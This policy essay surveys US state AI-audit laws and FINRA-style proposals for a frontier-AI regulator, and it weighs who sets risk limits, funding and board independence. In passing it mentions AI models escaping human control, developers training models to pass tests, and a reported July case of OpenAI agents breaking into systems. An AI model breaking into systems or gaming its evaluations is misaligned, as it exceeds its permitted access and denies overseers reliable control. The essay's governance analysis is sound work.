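Illinois lets almost anyone competent act as an auditor but doesn't tell them what level of safety to look for. Under another group of proposals, the state would choose the verifiers and, at least in theory, the level of safety. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019).

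In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company must buy regulation from one of them. Hadfield and Clark gave the example of commercial drones whose AI an attacker might fool. A government could set a maximum accident rate for these drones. One private regulator might require manufacturers to run a fixed set of simulated attacks, while another might monitor drones in flight and ground any that behaved strangely. If the second method prevented more accidents at a lower cost, manufacturers would move to that regulator. The government would track accident rates and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit.

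Licensing private verifiers lets the government supervise a handful of them instead of thousands of products. It also lets someone make money by inventing a better test, whereas an agency that writes its own tests has less reason to replace them.

The non-profit Fathom promotes a voluntary version in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. The state would set goals after hearing from the public and license "independent verification organisations" to write the technical criteria. A company whose model meets the criteria would earn a "gold standard" seal, and the state could add legal protection to encourage companies to take part. Fathom expects safer products to win customers, a process it calls a "race to the top". Philanthropists fund the organisation, which refuses money from corporations, including frontier developers.

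Fathom's voluntary system drops an important part of Hadfield and Clark's design, the requirement that companies choose a regulator. A careless drone maker could go without one, whereas under compulsory regulation it could at worst choose the weakest.

### How SB 813 shrank

California's SB 813 began as an ambitious version of this idea. In 2025, the bill would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" for renewable three-year terms, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An applicant would have submitted a plan for limiting risks to an acceptable level, including cyberattacks, weapons and AI models that escape control. Once designated, it could have certified models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met its requirements.

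A Senate committee held back California's SB 813 in May 2025. The bill returned in January 2026, rewritten so that a new state commission would designate the verifiers, but later versions dropped the commission. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the governor signed the remaining provisions on 9 September 2026.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), mainly sets duties for the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. It must also hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no safety goal, creates no certificate and requires nobody to hire a verifier. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend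 on the findings.

A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by a group that supported both measures, explains that only registered auditors may offer or carry out AI audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* lists further rules, including that auditors can't accept a job with a client while auditing it and that they can be removed from the register for a violation. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft. According to Citizen Portal's summary, its representative argued that a register without clear standards would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the state to identify standards, but the agency has until 2028 to do it.

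Illinois will therefore require frontier developers to have an audit but won't check whether the auditors are competent. California will check the competence of AI auditors, although it won't require an audit. The two schemes could work together even though they weren't designed to. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois requirement begins, so a developer that wanted its audit taken seriously could choose a verifier designated by California, and Illinois could easily make that choice compulsory.

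### Connecticut lets the verifier propose the limit

Connecticut has gone furthest towards licensing. The governor signed its law on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). From October 2027 until March 2031, the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot programme with up to five verifiers. Companies can choose whether to have their models verified.

Fathom announced that under this framework the state would set the safety goals, and quoted Hadfield to the same effect. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) leaves most of the goal-setting to the verifiers. Each applicant must describe the harms it will guard against and propose "acceptable levels of risk" for each, along with the measurements and targets it will use. The department then approves or rejects the applicant. It could refuse anyone whose limits were too loose, but the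 act does not require it to set a limit itself or to hold all five verifiers to the same one.

Licensing private verifiers is better than the Illinois arrangement, in which the developer writes its own thresholds, because a verifier has to show the state its risk limits before it can approve anyone. But licensing falls short of regulatory markets, where an elected government decides how much risk people should bear.

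Other states have done less. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires a study of whether to create a licensing scheme, with results due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. In Ohio, a House committee heard Fathom's case for a similar voluntary system in March 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026).

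| State | What the law does | Is an outside check compulsory? | Effect of the check in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Makes large frontier developers hire an auditor each year from 2028 | Yes | No special protection |
| Connecticut | Approves up to five verifiers in a pilot, 2027 to 2031 | No | A developer may use it as evidence in some private cases |
| California | Designates verifiers and registers auditors | No | Relevant, but not conclusive |
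| Virginia | Orders a study | No | None |

### What a certificate is worth in court

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of medicine, and the user is badly hurt. To win a negligence claim, the user normally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care if the chatbot was certified at the time of the injury. The user could have rebutted the presumption with contrary evidence, but most of it would have been in the developer's files, and a user who couldn't get it might have lost because of the certificate alone. The law firm Pillsbury suggested to clients in 2025 that certification could become a "strategic asset" offering legal protection and a better reputation. The final law contains no presumption, and a court may consider an audit without being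 bound by it.

In Connecticut, the developer may show the court that a verifier had approved the chatbot, but only in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, and only if the approval covered that particular harm. An approval limited to medical advice would not help if the chatbot encouraged a user to attack somebody. The developer can't use the approval at all if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier in an important way or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also can't use the approval against the attorney general or a state agency.

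Connecticut's rule is better because the benefit depends partly on the quality of the check. An injured user's lawyer can argue that the verifier ran too few tests, and a jury can give a weak approval little weight. Under a presumption of reasonable care, a certificate from the most lenient verifier would start with the same legal force as one from the strictest. But a modest benefit may attract few companies, in which case Connecticut will learn little from the pilot. The official evaluation is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the programme begins.

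### Better methods or easier passes

Supporters and critics of competing verifiers mostly disagree about what the verifiers would compete on. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government sets the required outcome, so a private regulator can win business only by achieving it at lower cost or with less trouble for the client. This competition could produce better tests. However, the cheapest way to appear to achieve the outcome is to check for it carelessly, and a client with something to hide may prefer a careless check.

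The danger is greater when verifiers also choose the limit. Suppose one Connecticut verifier accepts one dangerous answer in every 1,000 conversations about medicines and another accepts one in 100,000. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 5,000 conversations would pass with the first and fail with the second, so its developer would hire the first. Connecticut requires companies' participation to be transparent to the public, so a careful buyer might discover the difference, but most people would notice only that the chatbot had been verified.

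Fathom's race to the top depends on buyers who can tell a strict seal from a lenient one. Credit ratings before 2008 and TRUSTe's privacy seal are discouraging precedents, though neither case involved a regulator that measured the results and withdrew licences. They show how much a regulatory market depends on its regulator, but they don't prove that such a market would fail.

A regulator could measure how verified models perform in ordinary products. If models approved by one verifier gave dangerous medical advice three times as often as the rest, Connecticut would have good grounds to revoke that verifier's licence. The commissioner may revoke a licence when a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. This safeguard is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because a lenient verifier and a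 strict one would have identical records until the first disaster, and revoking a licence afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

The laws and proposals contain other safeguards. Fathom proposes revoking the licence of any verifier that loses its independence from industry. Connecticut requires verifiers to share data with the state and to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, setting or intended use. California tells its agency to consider suspending verifiers for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Most of these rules govern the verifier's conduct but let the client choose the verifier. Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee choose instead.

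To improve its pilot, Connecticut should set one limit for each type of harm and let verifiers compete only on how they test for it. It should also require companies to disclose any verifier that has turned them down, much as European notified bodies tell one another about withdrawn applications. The department could also pay a second verifier to repeat a random sample of tests, though the law provides no new money for the pilot.

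Agreements between states could undo some of this. Fathom hopes states will recognise each other's standards, as they do with driving licences, and Connecticut's evaluators must recommend legislation to allow this where appropriate. Recognition would save companies from repeating tests in 50 states. It would also let a developer get its seal in whichever state had the most lenient verifiers, unless the states first agreed on a minimum standard.

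### The federal options

Such a minimum could come from Congress, but the federal proposals are less advanced. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito first introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks on AI systems. An advisory committee would recommend qualifications for the people and organisations doing the checks. The bill would help supply the auditing standards that Illinois refers to, which barely exist, but it wouldn't require any developer to be audited. Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, has circulated as a draft, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has called for minimum standards. In late October 2026, the Transparency Coalition still described auditors as checking compliance with state law and "eventually federal law".

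The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the federal rules require independent audits and incident reports that are at least as strict. The state must first list the federal rules as equivalent, and a developer that then breaks them also violates the Illinois Act. Voluntary guidelines like those in the VET AI Act would not qualify, nor would the voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. Congress could still override the state laws without meeting this test. If it did so without requiring an audit, the Illinois audit requirement could end before any auditor had reported.

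## Proposals for a FINRA for frontier AI

If Congress replaces the state laws, it will have to decide who writes and enforces the federal rules. Several 2026 proposals would give most of that work to a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund it, and in most versions a government agency would supervise it.

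### How FINRA regulates brokers

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, explained how FINRA works in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). A firm that wants to trade securities for customers has to join FINRA, and its brokers have to register. More than 3,000 firms are members. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the SEC, the agency that supervises FINRA.

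If FINRA makes a minor change to its rule on how firms supervise their staff, the change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A complete rewrite of the rule first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA then examines firms to see whether they obey the rule. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

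FINRA writes rules, looks for violations and punishes them, and a firm it expels can hardly stay in business. By contrast, the FASB only writes rules, and Underwriters Laboratories can only withhold its mark. FINRA's board has 10 industry governors and 12 public ones, which gives the industry more seats than the PCAOB gives accountants.

FINRA's record is mixed. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, dealers had avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide, and the SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers only after Bernie Madoff's fraud. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports a complaint from Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk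 firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

### From a law student's essay to the developers' own plan

In April 2026 Thomas proposed copying this system for AI because cautious developers lose ground to their competitors. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety promise, saying it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Compulsory rules would hold every developer to the same standard. Congress could also exempt the regulator from antitrust law, which otherwise makes safety agreements between rivals legally risky.

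Thomas gave the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the regulator could suspend it and fine the developer. Thomas wanted to build this regulator out of the Frontier Model Forum, to which every major developer except xAI already belonged.

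The idea gained support after the government improvised its own controls. An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The same month, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted.

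Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on 25 June 2026, proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Until the FARO had written its own standards, each developer would write a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that the developer had followed it, much as Illinois will require. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also confirm to the FARO that it had followed its framework.

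Google's rules for auditors are weak. Auditors would read standard sets of documents, such as developers' published descriptions of their models. An auditor limited to those would struggle to discover a riskier model that the developer had left out. The developer could fix faults before the report became final, which is reasonable, but only the FARO would receive the report. Illinois will at least make developers publish a redacted copy, so the public would lose information if Congress adopted Google's plan and overrode the state law. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, also called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

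Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a stronger version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The organisation would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually keep some secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

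The words "up to" set no minimum, so a developer could hand over its model two days before release and still be taking part. Developers would probably resist a minimum of a full month, because that would be a long wait for companies that release a model about every two months. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wanted the organisation to start work before the end of the year.

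Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing. According to Kahn's account of that report, the SEC would be the supervisor. The plan's fees, board seats, testing period, rules for auditors and powers over releases did not become public. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a draft executive order to create a supervised body had failed to win enough support within the administration.

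The three developers then went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

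*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 2026) fills in many details missing from Thomas's earlier plan, and the table uses this later version.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | An enlarged part of the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government; no agency named | None |
| Funding | A levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Not disclosed |
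| Board | Independent members outnumber elected industry members by two or three | Independent and industry members | Mostly independent, with industry, government and open-source members | Not disclosed |
| Scope | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, including models for internal use | The same figure at first, then a test of cyber and weapons abilities | Models above set scores on ability tests, including foreign and open models | Testing before release and incident reports |
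| Testing window | No fixed period | No fixed period | Up to 30 days | Not disclosed |
| Outside auditors | The regulator's own staff audit developers | Professional firms audit each year | The organisation encourages a market of auditors | It would certify them |
| Power to block release | Yes; the government handles suspensions after release | Not spelled out | Yes, once testing is compulsory | Not spelled out |

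Certifying auditors would fill a gap, because California's criteria are not due until 2028. But the Standards Authority would let developers decide who is fit to audit them. Even Gujarat's factories, which chose their own auditors, didn't run the body that certified those auditors. Without a law behind it, the authority could bind only companies that agreed to its rules, and a developer facing suspension could leave. The three companies could reduce both problems by giving outsiders control of certification and signing contracts that make it expensive to quit.

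Thomas, Google and Hassabis do not ask Congress to set a limit on acceptable risk. Thomas would have Congress create the institution and leave the technical content to the industry, subject to the government's approval. That makes sense for test methods, which change quickly, but a legislature should still set the limit on risk.

### The White House accord

While the Standards Authority was taking shape, President Trump and the six company leaders signed their accord of 29 September. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which asks each company to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

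1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
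4. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards. The text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it specifies no penalty. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino.

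The third layer requires less than it seems to, because an auditor who checks that controls are operating as intended judges them by the company's own intentions. If a developer designs a filter to catch half of all requests for help with cyberattacks and it catches half, the filter passes. The AI Risk Management Framework likewise lets a company set its own limit. The fourth layer resembles the committees of independent directors that oversee company accounts. Those committees also hire the auditor and set the fee, while the accord mentions only receiving reports and seeing that the company acts on them.

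The accord also calls for an independent auditor but, as Desai points out, doesn't define independence. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and later audit them, or agree to leave the main risks out of its review. Desai wants auditors to disclose business ties before they start, use published criteria and let outsiders review their work. Her firm sells such audits, but readers can check her criticism against the accord's text.

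Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump said the same day that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

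### Industry money and industry votes

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept FINRA as a reasonable model but argue that the model's success depends on details the proposals leave open. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. All three worry most about independence, since a regulator funded by developers could go easy on them, as credit rating agencies did with banks. Giving public governors a majority, as FINRA does, only partly solves this, because people appointed to represent the public can develop interests of their own and drift from that role.

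One proposal would split the work into three parts and fund each differently. One group would write the specifications, which define what counts as "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable. Public-interest organisations would run the tests. RAND, for example, could contribute its experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

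The ban on industry money is stricter than the rule in accounting, where listed companies pay a compulsory fee. Such a fee works better with thousands of companies than with a dozen. If FINRA's 3,000 members split its budget equally, each would pay about $430,000 a year. Twelve AI developers would have to pay about $108 million each to raise the same sum. A regulator that depended on those payments would hesitate to drive one of the developers out of business.

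Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral funding would come from. Congress could provide it, but a later Congress could cut it. Philanthropists could also provide it, though many large fortunes now include shares in AI companies. Writing specifications is much cheaper than testing models, so a modest public endowment, paid once and invested, might be enough. An endowment would suit their plan best because neither developers nor politicians could easily take the money back.

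Thomas would instead collect a levy from companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, not only the frontier developers. The levy would also cover foreign models that run on American computers. But the largest suppliers are also few, and one of them, Google, is a developer too, so the levy would reduce the developers' influence without removing it. Thomas wants the law to set a minimum and a maximum rate, and the minimum would limit budget cuts like the PCAOB's.

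Thomas also changed his mind about the board. In April he would have given every member company a seat. By July he preferred that the companies elect a smaller number of representatives, so that no single company could easily push through a rule that suited it. New independent members would need the support of a majority of both the industry members and the independent members. Thomas argues that this requirement would produce members the industry respects. It would also let developers block any candidate they expected to be strict, and over several years the board could fill with people who had never worried them. The existing independent members should choose their successors, and the industry should be free to comment.

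Hassabis wants winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among the independent members. Thomas thinks judgement and experience of opposing powerful people matter more, and compares the ideal member to an activist investor. Thomas is probably right about most seats, because the staff would design the tests and the board would decide what to do about an unwelcome result. A few members would still need enough technical knowledge to notice when the staff or a developer was wrong.

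### Secrets, access and unfinished science

Unlike FINRA's inspectors, an AI regulator's staff might discover military secrets. They could find that a model can explain how to disable a power grid, and a hostile government would want both that finding and the regulator's access to unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. The public would see a rating, the developer would see the confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous abilities. A small group within the intelligence agencies would tell the testers about current threats but would not write the tests. The agencies should agree on these levels before the first alarming result, because they will be tempted to classify too much afterward.

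Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators' access and funding to be covered by the same contract. Developers now give evaluators access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse the next time. Under a contract lasting several years, a company could not withdraw its models without breaking its promise to pay. The contract would also cover models that only employees use, which Google's promise to the FARO before each release would not.

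The hardest problem is that nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the regulator should certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and describe its early test results as provisional. This approach is honest about the limits of testing and suits models that change every few weeks. But even a regulator that certifies only procedures should be able to stop a release when a test reveals an obvious danger.

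They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for research on privacy and other rights. Google would leave such everyday harms to existing law and limit the FARO to national security. *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objects that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. A narrow scope is defensible because a single regulator for everything would be slow to develop expertise in any one area. But Google's proposed tests of frontier ability also leave out models that escape human control, which is a serious omission after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July.

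### How much government a private regulator needs

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that regulators built on the FINRA model tend to become ordinary government agencies. When Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, it largely left stock exchanges to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably unused. In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more power to approve, change and enforce the rules. An AI regulator that could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market would attract demands for the same close supervision.

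The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving private bodies power to coerce others unless public officials have the final say. In a preliminary ruling in a case brought by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Close government supervision satisfies the courts but brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

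This is a good argument against giving a private regulator sole power over models already on sale, where a delay of weeks could do great harm. It matters less before release, because if a model cannot be sold until it passes, the public stays protected while the developer appeals, and the developer bears the cost of the delay. Congress could limit that cost by setting deadlines for the appeal, as Cato also recommends.

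Cato would replace the single regulator with several private evaluation bodies. One for cyberattacks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might report to the health department. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum tests. Federal agencies would make, or at least review, every decision to suspend a model or exclude a company.

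Dividing the testing by expertise makes sense, since a virologist knows little about network security. But a general-purpose model would need approval from several bodies, and its most worrying behaviour might span their subjects. For example, an agent that breaks into a laboratory's computers to obtain the design of a virus is a problem for both biology and security evaluators. Cato also wants evaluators to compete, which could favour lenient ones, as in Connecticut's pilot. Cato's common minimum would limit this if CAISI enforced it.

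Thomas answers the constitutional objection by giving the supervisor final authority. The supervisor would approve every rule, and could ask the regulator for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. The regulator would handle inspections and lighter penalties, while the government would suspend released models and impose large fines. This arrangement is close to Cato's, except that Thomas keeps a single regulator. It also depends heavily on the supervisor, which Thomas would build out of CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

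### Amodei's alternative and the supporters' reply

Amodei would give the government authority over releases from the start. In an essay published on 10 June, he compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models would have to be tested and audited, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed to meet high safety standards. He wanted a qualified third party to run the tests in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

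Sacks dismissed this as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. He said that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not accept the same limits, as Fortune reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Yet he thought Hassabis's plan had merit, according to Kahn. Delay alone cannot explain why he saw the two plans differently, because Hassabis also wants a compulsory test before release. A private regulator might test models faster, but only if it had enough staff.

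Supporters of the FINRA model say that a regulator with its own income could afford good AI engineers. Thomas puts their pay at about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies offer. Supporters say the regulator could also borrow engineers from the developers to help draft technical rules. It could update a test immediately and let the supervisor object afterwards, as FINRA does with minor rules, although Thomas said in July that the supervisor would have to approve all new rules. He also argues that a private board could keep some independence now that the president can dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies.

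Some of these advantages are not unique to self-regulation. Thomas concedes that Congress could let an agency pay high salaries, charge fees and change its rules quickly, but says that it has never given one agency all these freedoms and has repeatedly given them to private regulators. This judgement is realistic about Congress, but it also concerns what developers will accept. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports critics' fear that developers will accept only rules that suit large companies. Thomas replies that a company already spending billions on computing can afford to comply. This is true of today's frontier developers, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability may fall, and smaller companies will then come under rules written before they had a vote.

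Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who leads the non-profit research organisation LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but told Kahn that there had to be a clear route to compulsory rules. The Standards Authority currently has no such route. Thomas suggested one that would not need to wait for Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust suits, and federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that met standards approved by CAISI. Losing government contracts would be a real penalty for most developers, but it would not stop one of them from releasing a dangerous model to everybody else. To prevent such a release, the government would need the power that Amodei wants.
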